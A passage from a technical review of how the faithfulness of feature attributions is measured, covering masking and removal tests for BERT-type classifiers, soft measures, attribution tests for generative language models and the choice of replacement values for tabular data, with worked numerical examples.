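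On the Wikipedia comments, the two models perform almost equally well, but progressively replacing words with unknown symbols left the label unchanged throughout for 9% of inputs with BERT and 86% with RoBERTa. About 91% of the comments in the validation set are inoffensive, so most of BERT's label changes must have been from inoffensive to toxic. Neither model's response is wrong, because a row of unknown symbols is neither toxic nor inoffensive, and the training data don't determine how to label it (premise 3).

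This comparison varies both the architecture and the seed. Crothers and colleagues cite earlier work by Zafar and colleagues that varied only the seed. In that work, models with the same architecture and comparable performance got very different faithfulness scores when their starting weights differed.

In one of their examples, a BERT-type classifier rates "The beautiful images and solemn words" as positive with a probability of 99%. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" with the unknown symbol lowers the probability to 72%. Replacing "The" as well raises it to 86%, and then replacing "and" raises it to 95%. Deleting the words instead gives a similar pattern, and the one remaining word, "words", is still rated 95% positive. The ranking of the words looks sensible, but the explanation gets the worst possible fidelity score because the label never changes.

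Crothers and colleagues also measured how far the altered texts move from the originals inside the networks. They averaged the vectors in the second-to-last layer to get one vector per text, then measured its distance from the centre of the unaltered texts. The distance grew as they masked more words. Two replacements were enough to move the film reviews, which have about 12 tokens each, outside the region of the originals. A couple of replacements had little effect on the Wikipedia comments, which have about 97 tokens, but BERT's label changed only after 70% of the tokens were replaced, on average. They infer that the unfamiliarity of the altered texts may itself cause many label changes, which is plausible, though they did not test it separately.

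They suggest that fidelity measures "sensitivity to iterative masking", and that a low value can be desirable. If a comment remains inoffensive whichever words are removed, a model that changes its label is making an error, like those an attacker can cause by swapping a word. The value is also easy to change. When they trained the BERT classifier for Civil Comments further on texts altered by attackers, its fidelity on ordinary comments rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the kind of attack.

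They advise against using such scores to decide which of two models is more interpretable, but still recommend them for comparing explainers on one model. That comparison is safe for the single-word classifier, because f(mask) is the same whichever explainer is under test. It is less safe for longer texts, because different explainers remove different words and so produce different damaged texts, and accidents of training may affect some of these more than others.

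### Making damaged text familiar

One way to address the problem of unfamiliar inputs is to train on them. ROAR, a retraining test from Hooker and colleagues, does this with a new model, so it does not test the original one. It also judges large sets of explanations at once. It can show that LIME is better than random scores across a dataset, but not whether the attribution for a single review is faithful.

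EVAL-X, from Jethani and colleagues, trains a single separate model on inputs with missing features and uses it to score individual explanations. This evaluation model may rely on different words from the classifier that made the predictions. If the classifier relied on "but" and the evaluation model relies on "delightful", an attribution that correctly identifies "but" will score badly.

Hase and colleagues instead train the original model differently, using a procedure they call counterfactual training. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label as the full text. They remove tokens at random because running a real explainer at every training step would take far too much computation. The model learns to predict the label from whatever tokens remain, so its output for a review with missing words can be read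 as roughly the probability of a positive label given the remaining words.

With this training, BERT's accuracy on damaged SNLI texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the replacement rules almost disappeared, apart from a gap of 2.23 points between the attention mask and the zero vector when 80% of the tokens were removed. Accuracy on undamaged texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The largest loss was 1.46 points, on a task about clinical trial results, and there was no loss on a fact-checking task.

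The training also changed what the measures reported. These are the scores of three explainers for BERT on SNLI, in percentage points, averaged over keeping or removing 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens:

| Explainer | Sufficiency, standard training (lower is better) | Sufficiency, counterfactual training | Comprehensiveness, standard training (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual training |
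|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |

Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME under standard training but worse sufficiency under counterfactual training, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. Part of the change may be real, since the two kinds of training produce different models, which can rely on different words. But the reversal suggests that comparing explainers on a single standard model does not avoid the problem.

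Scores often got worse after counterfactual training, and worsened more for explainers that search directly for the best-scoring words. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier with unfamiliar inputs to find some set of words that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. They warn against preferring standard models just because they look easier to explain. They do not claim to have entirely removed the influence of the seed.

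*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a family of changes to the input. An attribution is faithful only if its scores predict the effects of those changes within a set tolerance and the model's training covered the changed inputs. For masking, this means that the model must have processed masked contexts during training. The definition therefore can't be used to judge attributions for a finished model that was not trained this way, and these are the models that outsiders most often need to examine.

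### Removing part of a word

Soft masking needs no retraining. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) partly masks every word instead of removing a few words completely. The attribution scores must lie between 0 and 1. To test comprehensiveness, each number in a word's embedding is set to 0 with a probability equal to the word's score. If "delightful" has a score of 0.9 and its embedding has 300 numbers, about 30 of them stay unchanged. For "plot", with a score of 0.1, about 270 stay unchanged. To test sufficiency, the probability is 1 minus the score, so "delightful" keeps about 270 numbers and "plot" about 30.

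They divide the result by the fall in probability when the whole input is zeros. Let D be the fall after soft masking, counted as 0 if the probability rises, and D₀ the fall for the all-zero input. Then

- soft comprehensiveness = D / D₀, with the important words damaged most
- soft sufficiency = 1 − D / D₀, with the important words damaged least

Higher values are better for both soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency, whereas lower values are better for ordinary sufficiency. Suppose the predicted probability is 0.90 for the full review and 0.40 for the all-zero input, so the difference, D₀, is 0.50. If the probability is 0.60 when the important words are damaged, soft comprehensiveness is (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.50 = 0.60. If it is 0.80 when they are mostly intact, soft sufficiency is 1 − (0.90 − 0.80) / 0.50 = 0.80. Both measures use the sizes of the attribution scores as well as their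 order, and neither requires choosing how many words to remove.

Zhao and Aletras tested the measures on four classification tasks with BERT-type models and five explainers. They calculated each measure's diagnosticity, which is how often it rated a real attribution above a random one for the same text. Diagnosticity averaged 52.9% for soft comprehensiveness, against 39.4% for the ordinary version, and 46.2% for soft sufficiency, against 34.9%. The soft versions did better, but random guessing would score 50%. Scores also varied widely between tasks. On news articles, diagnosticity was 64.9% for soft comprehensiveness and only 29.4% for soft sufficiency.

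For one of the news articles, ordinary comprehensiveness was 0.186 for Integrated Gradients and 0.194 for random scores, too close to distinguish them. Soft comprehensiveness was 0.997 for Integrated Gradients and 0.003 for random scores. Zhao and Aletras present such cases as a strength of the soft measures. Later work on generative models gives a reason for caution. The amount of damage to the text depends on the scores themselves, so an explainer that gives every word a high score destroys most of the text in the soft comprehensiveness test, whether or not it ranks the words correctly.

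### Prompts and generated answers

Removal tests on BERT-type classifiers have changed little. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) removes the top 10% to 90% of tokens and reports the fall in probability and the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. Its explainer scores best on both measures. However, the explainer produces many candidate attributions, deletes the top words of each, and discards the candidates for which the probability falls too little, so it has already selected for what the final test measures.

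Generative models such as Llama and GPT write text by predicting one token after another and usually have no mask token, so researchers must find something else to put in a removed word's place. These models also output a whole text, so researchers must decide what counts as a change in the output.

Researchers remove words from a text in several ways. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the most influential tokens with whitespace. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses the attention mask to hide up to 20% of the context, because deleting tokens would shift positions and require retokenizing the text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences of the prompt with the end-of-text token. This last choice seems risky because training gives that token a definite meaning, so it is hardly neutral.

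When the model's probabilities are available, the simplest score is the probability of the original answer. The attribution-graph study uses it to plot a deletion curve, removing the prompt's sentences one after another, starting with the most important. *DMDIntel* reports the drops in confidence and accuracy. The drop in accuracy depends on human labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using.

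Another score uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compare the distributions before and after removal by their Hellinger distance,

H = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of token i before and after. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions without overlap. If "positive" and "negative" go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, H is about 0.32. For longer answers they repeat the calculation at every fifth generated token and average the results.

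Huang and Chan use this distance to examine the soft measures, which other researchers had already adapted to generative models. *Noiser* (2025), for example, adds soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency into one faithfulness score. In the version Huang and Chan study, each word's whole embedding is randomly kept or set to zero. In the sufficiency test, the attribution score is the probability of keeping the word, so an explainer with a higher average score keeps more words. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and reached 0.089. Random scores ranked second of eight methods on soft sufficiency, just behind Huang and Chan's new explainer, which kept 62 words.

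Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. Scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01 average 0.36. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5, and their order stays the same. Two explainers with the same π keep the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

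After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models, as they should. But on comprehensiveness, they still beat three of the eight explainers on one model and two on the other. The replacement rule may be part of the problem. The measure divides by the effect of zeroing the entire prompt, which should be the largest possible effect. On one question-answering task, however, randomly damaging part of the prompt changed the output 1.9 times as much as zeroing all of it. An all-zero prompt is evidently not a natural endpoint for these models, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may still differ from natural text.

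Many commercial models return only text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes whole sentences from the prompt, has the model write a new answer, and compares it with the old one. Suppose a prompt lists facts about a chemist, the answer includes "She spent her career in Geneva", and an attribution selects the fact about Geneva. The sufficiency test gives the model only this fact, while the comprehensiveness test gives it all the others. A separate model then judges whether the new answer implies the sentence about Geneva, so that a change of wording does not count as a loss, as it would in an exact comparison.

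Rezaee and colleagues define sufficiency and comprehensiveness by how much of the original sentence remains. A good attribution has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness under these definitions, the opposite of the usual directions, so readers need to check which definitions a paper uses before comparing figures. Because of sampling, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the test needs a second answer to the full prompt as a reference point.

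A chat model can also report directly that it lacks information. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked models to list the words that mattered for a classification. They replaced those words with "REDACTED" and asked for the classification again in a new session, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The list counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify the text. This test needs no probabilities, and the prompt can explain what the marker means, whereas no instruction could explain a zero vector. Adding the explanation hardly changed accuracy on intact texts. Faithfulness varied with model and task. For the largest Llama 2 model, the word lists were faithful on two of the four tasks.

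This test resembles comprehensiveness, but with no limit on the number of words removed. A model that listed every word would therefore pass, although Madsen and colleagues did not observe this in a variant where the model redacted the text itself. They discarded every text the model had misclassified, so their results don't cover explanations of mistakes.

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers removal tests unreliable for large language models and points to two effects that distort them in opposite directions. First, the model may have the removed information stored in its parameters. If the chemist in the prompt is famous, the model may still write about Geneva after the sentence that mentions it is removed, and an attribution that correctly named that sentence will look wrong. Second, the model may refuse to answer a prompt full of gaps. A refusal changes the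 output completely, and the test counts this change as influence of the removed words, which they may never have had.

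## Removing values from a table

Most models trained on a table need a value in every column, so a removal test has to replace each removed value with another. BERT has a mask token for this purpose, but most table models have no equivalent.

Some models accept empty cells. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, can learn how to handle them, but only if the training data contain some. Pereira and colleagues filled every gap before training, using the median for numeric columns and the most frequent category for categorical columns, so their XGBoost models had no empty cells to learn from.

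Some categorical columns include a value such as "not stated", which the model treats as another category rather than as a blank. If people who skip the occupation question are often out of work, the model can learn to treat "not stated" as evidence of a low income. Replacing "clerical" with "not stated" then compares a clerical worker with someone who skipped the question, rather than hiding the occupation. If the training data had no such category, the model has not learned how to respond to it.

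### Zero, the average or a random value

The easiest replacement for a number is 0, but what 0 means depends on how the developer scaled the column. Suppose the worker is 39 and a logistic regression adds 0.02 to its logit for every year of age. The logit is the weighted sum that the model converts into a probability p, and it equals the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

| Scale of the age column | Age that 0 stands for | Effect of setting age to 0 |
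|---|---|---|
| Years | newborn | logit falls by 0.78 |
| Rescaled so that 19 to 99 becomes 0 to 1 | 19 | logit falls by 0.40 |
| Standardised, with a mean age of 45 | 45 | logit rises by 0.12 |

The three versions of the model make identical predictions for every worker because their weights are adjusted to each scale. The removal test still gives a different result for each version, and even the sign changes.

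In *BASED-XAI*, a study from the bank Capital One, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) prefer replacing removed table values with the column's median rather than 0. They state this as a belief and did not test it against replacement with 0. The median has the advantage of meaning the same thing on every scale, and it is safer than the mean for skewed columns. If nine workers in ten have no capital gains and the tenth has $10,000, the mean is $1,000, a value that nobody in the table has.

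Replacing a value with a constant can't test a feature in rows that already have that value, though. The clerical worker from the first example works 40 hours a week. If 40 is also the median, replacing her hours with the median changes nothing, and hours appear irrelevant to her prediction. Capital gains likewise appear irrelevant for the nine workers who have none, even if the model treats the lack of gains as strong evidence of a low income.

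Replacing a value with random values from its column avoids this blind spot. The tester draws many replacements, runs the model on each and averages the outputs. For a nonlinear model, the result can differ from running the model once on the average value. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) use the example of a classifier that outputs 1/(1 + e^(−x²)), where x is the difference between a measurement and its normal value. The output rises as x moves away from 0 in either direction, as the risk from unusually low or high blood pressure might. For a patient with x = 2, the output is 0.98. Replacing x with an average of 0 gives 0.50, a fall of 0.48. If equal shares of the population have x = −1, 0 and 1, random replacement gives an average output of 0.65, a fall of 0.33.

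Random draws also make each result depend on the rest of the table. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) built two artificial datasets of patients with two measurements each, X₁ and X₂. The outcome was X₁ + 0.2X₂ for every patient in the first dataset, while the second included a distant group that followed a different formula. They then explained the output for one patient far from that group, where the two models behaved identically. SHAP, which replaced removed values with values from the whole dataset, gave X₂ a positive score under the first model and a negative score under the second.

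Gajewski and colleagues consider this a flaw in SHAP, which seems too strong. It is a flaw if readers take the score to describe how the model behaves for patients like this one, but someone who wants to compare a patient with the whole population should expect the answer to depend on the population. Gajewski and colleagues' own explainer adds random noise to the patient's values, in proportion to how much each column varies in the data, and measures how much the output varies.

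Correlated columns are a problem whichever replacement value the tester picks. Suppose a worker is 60 and has 38 years of work experience. If the tester replaces only the age with the median, say 37, the resulting worker started work a year before birth. The combination is impossible even though each value is ordinary, so the model's output for it is as doubtful as its output for a damaged sentence. Hameed and colleagues cite work by the statistician Giles Hooker and others showing that such correlations bias explainers that vary each feature without regard to the others.

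One remedy is to draw only ages that fit the remaining columns. For this worker, the years of experience might limit the draws to ages between 55 and 65, so the output would hardly change even if the model relied heavily on age. Another remedy is to drop the age column and retrain, but this tests a different model. Developers who know which columns belong together can also replace them as a group, but then the test can't separate the influence of age from that of experience.

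### Faithfulness defined by gradients

Small changes avoid most impossible combinations, since a worker aged 60.1 is about as believable as one aged 60. Potyka and colleagues use small changes to give two mathematical definitions of faithfulness for models whose output changes smoothly with continuous inputs.

An attribution is locally qualitatively faithful if every score has the right sign. If a feature's score is positive, slightly raising the feature's value must raise the probability of the class, and slightly lowering it must lower the probability. A negative score requires the reverse. "Slightly" means within some distance ε of the input, where ε may differ between inputs. Without this limit, the definition would often be impossible to meet. In the example with x², the output falls from 0.56 at x = −0.5 to 0.50 at x = 0, then rises to 0.73 at x = 1, so neither sign is correct over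 the whole range.

Quantitative faithfulness concerns the size of the scores. Let C be the probability of the class, s(x) the scores and h a small change to the features. Potyka and colleagues require that

C(x + h) = C(x) + h·s(x) + e(h),

where the error e(h) shrinks faster than h itself, so that e(h)/‖h‖ approaches 0 as h does. They prove that only one attribution meets this condition, the gradient of C. The result is less surprising than it may sound, because the condition is the usual definition of a gradient with s(x) written in its place. They also acknowledge that quantitative faithfulness could be defined in other ways.

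Potyka and colleagues then checked four explainers on logistic regressions for three datasets with only continuous columns, covering banknotes, breast tumours and diabetes. The weights of a logistic regression give the correct order of the gradient scores. The average rank correlation with the weights was 1.000 for the gradient and between 0.976 and 1.000 for LIME. For SHAP it was 0.166, −0.073 and 0.272 on the three datasets. They conclude that SHAP does not seem to capture the model's behaviour at all.

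A simpler explanation is that the low correlations mostly reflect a difference in what the methods measure. SHAP compares a patient with other patients, while the gradient describes the effect of a small change. If a model just adds up weighted inputs, the Shapley value of a column is its weight times the difference between the record's value and the average. A patient with an average body mass index therefore gets a score of 0 for that column, however much the model relies on it. In the diabetes model, body mass index had the second-largest weight, 2.855, yet SHAP gave it −0.006 for the first test patient, which would be normal for someone slightly below the average.

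The gradient can also be small when a feature's total effect is large. In the example with x², a patient with x = 3 has an output of 0.9999, and the gradient there is only about 0.0007 because the output is already close to its maximum. Setting x to 0 would lower the output by 0.50. If a removal measure compared x with features that have steeper gradients but smaller total effects, it would therefore reject the gradient, even though the gradient is the only attribution that satisfies the quantitative definition.

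Neither definition applies to categories, because an occupation such as "clerical" can't be raised or changed by a small amount. Software can still compute a gradient for a one-hot vector, since a neural network accepts any numbers as input. But this gradient describes changes such as from (1, 0, 0) to (0.99, 0, 0), and the second vector doesn't represent any occupation. The definitions also exclude random forests and XGBoost, which are among the most common models for tables, because their outputs change in jumps. Potyka and colleagues suggest LIME as a natural substitute in such cases, but using it brings back the problem of choosing replacement values.

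### One category, five answers

A small example shows how much the result of removing a category depends on what replaces it. Suppose a model adds 2 to its logit for "clerical", 0 for "sales" and −1 for "managerial". In the training data, 50% of workers are clerical, 30% are in sales and 20% are managers. A clerical worker's other columns contribute −0.5, so her logit is 1.5, and the model gives a probability of 0.82 that she earns at most $50,000.

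| Replacement for "clerical" | What the model receives | Fall in the logit | Fall in the probability | Does the label flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.44 | yes |
| Average one-hot vector | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.2 | 0.24 | no |
| Most common category | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | no |
| Random draw from the data | any of the three | 1.2 on average | 0.26 on average | in half of the draws |
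| Random different category | sales or managerial, equally often | 2.5 on average | 0.54 on average | always |

With the random draw, the logit stays the same with probability 0.5, falls by 2 with probability 0.3 and falls by 3 with probability 0.2, for an average fall of 1.2. With the random different category, it falls by 2 or 3 with equal probability.

Her occupation thus looks decisive under some rules and irrelevant under others, for the same model and worker. The ranking of features also depends on the rule. If replacing her weekly hours lowered the logit by 1.5, an attribution that ranks occupation first would be right under only two of the five rules.

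The all-zero vector is the hardest rule to defend, because its result can change even when the model's predictions for real workers don't. Adding 1 to all three weights, making them +3, +1 and 0, and subtracting 1 from the constant that the model adds for everybody leaves those predictions unchanged, since each real worker has exactly one occupation. But the all-zero vector now lowers the logit by 3 instead of 2, while the other four rules give the same results. Training data cannot determine which set of weights is correct, so in practice the choice depends on technical settings such as a penalty on large weights, much as a classifier's response to a row of unknown symbols depends on accidents of training.

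Some developers leave out the column for one category to save space, so zeros in all the remaining columns mean that category. If they left out "sales", a tester who sets the occupation columns to zero to remove a clerical worker's occupation actually changes it to sales, though the resulting input is at least valid.

The average vector lowers the logit by the same amount as the random draw, but only because this model adds up its inputs. A decision tree usually splits on whether the "clerical" column is above 0.5. If 60% of workers are clerical, the average vector has 0.6 in that column, so the tree treats everybody as clerical. If no category reaches half, every column is below the threshold and the average vector has the same effect as all zeros.

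Replacing an occupation with the most common category always gives a valid input, but it shows no effect of occupation for clerical workers, who make up half of the table. For a manager, the same replacement raises the logit by 3. Using a random draw instead compares the worker with the workforce as a whole, while using a random different category measures how the output would change if she had another job. Both comparisons are sensible, so a published comprehensiveness score for a table is hard to interpret unless the authors say which one they used.

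### Valid categories and three guardrails

Hameed and colleagues tested replacement rules of this kind on one synthetic and four public datasets. They trained a small neural network on each dataset and ranked its features with Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. They then replaced the features one after another, starting with the most important, and recorded how well the network still performed. They report 1,350 experiments in total, which would require five baselines for the explainers, but they list only four.

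Their curves show how well the model predicts the true labels, so they mix what the model relied on with whether it was right to rely on it. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this problem. It matters less for comparing replacement rules than for judging a single explanation.

They make two changes for categorical columns. First, they add up the scores of all the one-hot columns that belong to one feature. Suppose an explainer gives +0.10 to "clerical is 1", +0.05 to "sales is 0" and +0.03 to "managerial is 0". A 0 can have a score because not being in sales is also information. The total for occupation is 0.18. Without the addition, weekly hours, at 0.06, would rank between "clerical" and "sales", so the tester would replace part of the occupation, then the hours, then the rest of the occupation. One drawback of adding the scores is that positive and negative ones can cancel.

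Second, they replace a category only with another valid category. Their three rules then work as follows:

| Rule | For a number | For a category |
|---|---|---|
| Median | the column's median | the most common category |
| Marginal | a random value from the column | a random draw from the data |
| Maximum distance | the value furthest from the original | a random different category |

In the three-category example, these rules lower the logit by 0, 1.2 and 2.5. The changes affect much of the data, because the eight categorical columns of the income table become 100 one-hot columns. With both changes, the performance curves became smoother.

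Hameed and colleagues also add three guardrails to each plot to show where a curve can be trusted:

- A horizontal line marks the performance of a model trained on shuffled labels, which has learned nothing useful. If the curve drops below this line, the model is doing worse than one without any knowledge, so something other than lost information is probably responsible.
- A vertical line marks the rank of the best of four columns of random numbers, which they add to the data. Features that rank below a column of noise are probably unimportant, and changes in the curve beyond this point mean little.
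- A second curve shows what happens when features disappear in random order. A useful ranking should make performance fall faster than this.

They use the first two lines to score the replacement rules. The score, which they call the infeasible area, is the area above the curve and below the horizontal line, up to the vertical line. With a separate ranking for each record, it averaged 0.007 for the median, 0.008 for the marginal rule and 0.024 for maximum distance. With one ranking for the whole dataset, the areas were 0.003, 0.004 and 0.012.

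Under the maximum distance rule, performance on the synthetic data collapsed within the first 15% of features. Such a collapse on a deletion curve normally counts as a sign of a good explanation, but here the extreme replacement values caused it. Even under this rule, the income table sometimes stayed above the horizontal line. Hameed and colleagues attribute this to the table's many categorical columns, where a random different category is still an ordinary value.

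The same figures don't show whether the median or a random value is better. The difference between 0.007 and 0.008 is tiny, and the infeasible area measures only damage to performance, while a good rule must also remove the information. Replacing every value with itself would leave performance unchanged and give an infeasible area of 0, but it would remove nothing. Using the most common category comes close to this for half of the workers in the example.

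Capital One's developer guide *Ablation studies to validate XAI methods for tabular data* illustrates the procedure by replacing values with their column's mean, a method the experiments did not include. In one-hot columns, the mean is a fraction that matches no category, and Hameed and colleagues explicitly advise against using it.

### When the test repeats the explainer

The May 2026 benchmark by Pereira and colleagues shows another way the replacement rule can determine the result of a comparison. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of 32 datasets and explained predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation. For each dataset, they chose up to five records per class that all three models classified correctly, and up to five that all three misclassified.

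They used two measures of faithfulness, the Faithfulness Estimate and Selectivity. Selectivity summarises a deletion curve that removes the most important features first, so lower is better. A higher Faithfulness Estimate is better, but they reverse its sign in their table so that lower is better, as with their other measures. A reader who misses this will mistake the best explainer for the worst. They sorted the models into ten groups by classification quality. The table in this report gives the range of the group averages, with the usual sign for the Faithfulness Estimate.

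| Explainer | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.63 |

Feature ablation seems to score far higher than the other two explainers on the Faithfulness Estimate. On Selectivity, all three score almost the same, and the averages within any one group differ by at most about 0.04. Pereira and colleagues suspect that the high correlations arise because feature ablation and the Faithfulness Estimate use "similar perturbation logic". They consider Selectivity the fairer measure for comparing feature ablation with the other two.

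Their suspicion is almost certainly right. Feature ablation is another name for omission, which got a perfect correlation in Zhou and Shah's comparison because the measure repeated the explainer's calculation. The correlation is perfect for any model and any replacement rule if the explainer and the test use the same rule. The only exception is a record for which all the changes are equal, which leaves the correlation undefined. The values below 1 in the benchmark suggest that the explainer and the test did not match exactly.

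A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the rule was sensible. Suppose that setting each of three columns to zero in turn lowers the logit by 2, 1.5 and 0.4, and that replacing each with its median or most common category lowers it by 0, 0.9 and 0.3. These are the scores that feature ablation gives under each rule. Each set of scores gets a correlation of 1.00 when the test uses the same rule and −0.12 when it uses the other.

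SHAP and Integrated Gradients can also benefit when their baseline matches the test's replacement rule, since both need a value to stand in for an absent feature. Hameed and colleagues varied the explainer's baseline separately from the replacement rule. They measured how far the performance curve ran below the curve for random order, averaged over all three rules. With a separate ranking for each record, explainers did best when their baseline was training records of the opposite class, scoring 0.229. A sample of all training records scored 0.195, the column medians 0.081, and the five most similar records 0.037. The medians scored low even though one of the three tests also used medians, so matching a test's rule doesn't guarantee a good result on this measure. However, the averages don't show how the median baseline did in the matching test alone.

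Using a different rule in the test does not fully solve the problem either. An explainer that compares a worker with the average worker may lose points for failing to predict what happens when her values are set to zero, which it was not designed to predict. Running the test under several defensible rules and reporting all the results seems more informative. If one explainer scores best under all of them, the choice of rule matters less.

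#### Half a clerical worker

Pereira and colleagues one-hot encoded the categories and used each column's mean as the baseline for feature ablation. The mean of a one-hot column is the share of records in that category, so the baseline contains the fractional values that Hameed and colleagues warn against. If the software also treats each one-hot column as a separate feature, removing "clerical" from the three-category record turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0, 0), which describes a worker who is half clerical and has no other occupation. This lowers the logit by 1, which none of the five rules in the earlier table does.

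The effect on the benchmark is hard to estimate. On average, 37% of a dataset's columns were categorical, but the share ranged from none to all. Two of the three model types were tree-based, and trees turn fractions into all-or-nothing answers. LIME's low scores may also have other causes. Pereira and colleagues point to its sensitivity to the size of the neighbourhood from which it draws altered copies, and they used 200 copies per record.

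### Defaults borrowed from images

Many tools for testing attributions come from research on images, and some of their assumptions make little sense for tables. In Quantus, the software library that Pereira and colleagues used, Selectivity is a measure for images. To run it, they had to reshape each record so that the library would treat every column as a pixel.

An earlier study of tables by Haug and colleagues replaced values only by Gaussian blur. Blurring replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which works reasonably well in a photograph because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. In a table, the neighbours of "age" are whichever columns the file lists next to it. Blurring would mix a worker's age with her weekly hours, and reordering the columns would change the result. Hameed and colleagues object that blurring a table can produce extreme values unlike any in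 the data.

Gajewski and colleagues ran their faithfulness measures with two baselines, "uniform" and "black". In an image, black is a real colour and often a plausible background, but a wine's acidity has no equivalent value. If black means 0, as it does for pixels, then it could be the column's minimum, its average or an impossible value, depending on how the column is scaled.

Their results depend heavily on this setting. They compared eight versions of three explainers on images of handwritten digits, a table of wines and a table of patients with Parkinson's disease, and reported average ranks from 1 (best) to 8. These are the ranks on Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate for four of the versions, where VARSHAP is their own explainer:

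| Explainer | Correlation, uniform | Correlation, black | Estimate, uniform | Estimate, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, values sampled from the data | 2.13 | 6.63 | 2.13 | 6.63 |
| VARSHAP, medium noise | 2.75 | 5.38 | 2.63 | 4.50 |
| Kernel SHAP, zeros | 5.63 | 3.75 | 5.63 | 3.88 |
| LIME, medium sparsity setting | 6.38 | 3.25 | 6.88 | 3.00 |

The order almost reverses between the two baselines. Kernel SHAP with sampled values is the best of all eight versions under "uniform" and the worst under "black". Kernel SHAP with zeros does better under "black", as expected if tests favour explainers that replace removed values in a similar way. LIME also does better under "black", but a shared replacement rule is a less obvious explanation for that.

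The ranks pool the digits with the two tables, so they don't show how much of the reversal comes from tables. Black is also a more natural choice for the digits than for the tables. Gajewski and colleagues removed a categorical column from the Parkinson's data, so they didn't have to decide what black would mean for a category.

### Table rows written out as text

Developers increasingly give tables to language models by writing each row as text, for example "age:50 workclass:private". This seems to solve the problem of having no blank value to put in place of a removed one, because the text can omit the field. It also creates a new problem, because removal methods for text work on tokens, which may not match the table's columns.

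Burton and Al Moubayed (2023), in *SHAP Explanations for Multimodal Text-Tabular Models*, give the example of a row in a film table that contained "Runtime (Minutes): 98 | Rating: 6.8". The standard text version of SHAP groups neighbouring tokens and removes them together, and one group ran from the 98 to the decimal point in the rating. Removing this group left the last digit of the rating, 8, where the runtime had been, so the row now described an 8-minute film with no rating. The model's response to this altered row is weak evidence of whether it relied on the original runtime. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TabSHAP*, describe the same problem for "Age: 50", which can lose its first digit and become "Age: 0".

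The standard method also gives scores to column names and to separators such as colons and vertical bars. These are the same in every row, so they can't explain why the model treats one row differently from another.

Burton and Al Moubayed's solution is to remove values before writing the row as text. Their method replaces each absent table value as a whole with values from 100 training records, and replaces absent words in free-text fields with the mask token. They compared the resulting feature rankings with those of the standard method for the same models and rows. Changing only how features were removed reordered many of them, with an average agreement of 0.46 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones.

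To test which method is better, they trained one model four times with different random seeds and checked whether a simple classifier could tell from the SHAP values which copy had produced them. On a scale where 1 means the classifier could only guess, their method scored 0.853 and the standard one 0.659. Explanations that depend less on the seed are better, for the reasons Hase and colleagues give. But this result covers only one model and one dataset of job postings, and an explainer that gave every copy the same arbitrary values would score even higher.

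Chaudhary and colleagues avoid replacement values by leaving whole fields, such as "age:50", out of the prompt, so they need neither a false age nor an average category. They applied this to a language model with 8 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on rows from the income table and a table of heart patients. To explain a prediction, they compare the model's class probabilities with and without various sets of fields. They then test the explanation by deleting fields in ranked order and recording the probability of the original class. This probability fell sharply on both tables.

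Omitting a field is neutral only if the model has learned to handle incomplete rows, and fine-tuning on complete rows doesn't teach it that. The deletion test also removes fields the same way the explainer does, so it partly repeats the explainer's own measurements. Both baselines were weak. One was a random order, and the other ranked features by their importance to a separate XGBoost model. A ranking for a different model should lose this test even if it is perfectly faithful to that model. The curves support the claim that the rankings contain information about the language model, but they don't show that the method beats another explainer of the same model.

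AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, instead replace values in the prompt, so that each value stays whole. They grouped the rows of three financial tables into five clusters and took replacements from the cluster averages. An average is a reasonable replacement for a number, but for a category it would again be a fraction. They analysed only numerical columns, which left out 9 of the 21 features in a table of loans.

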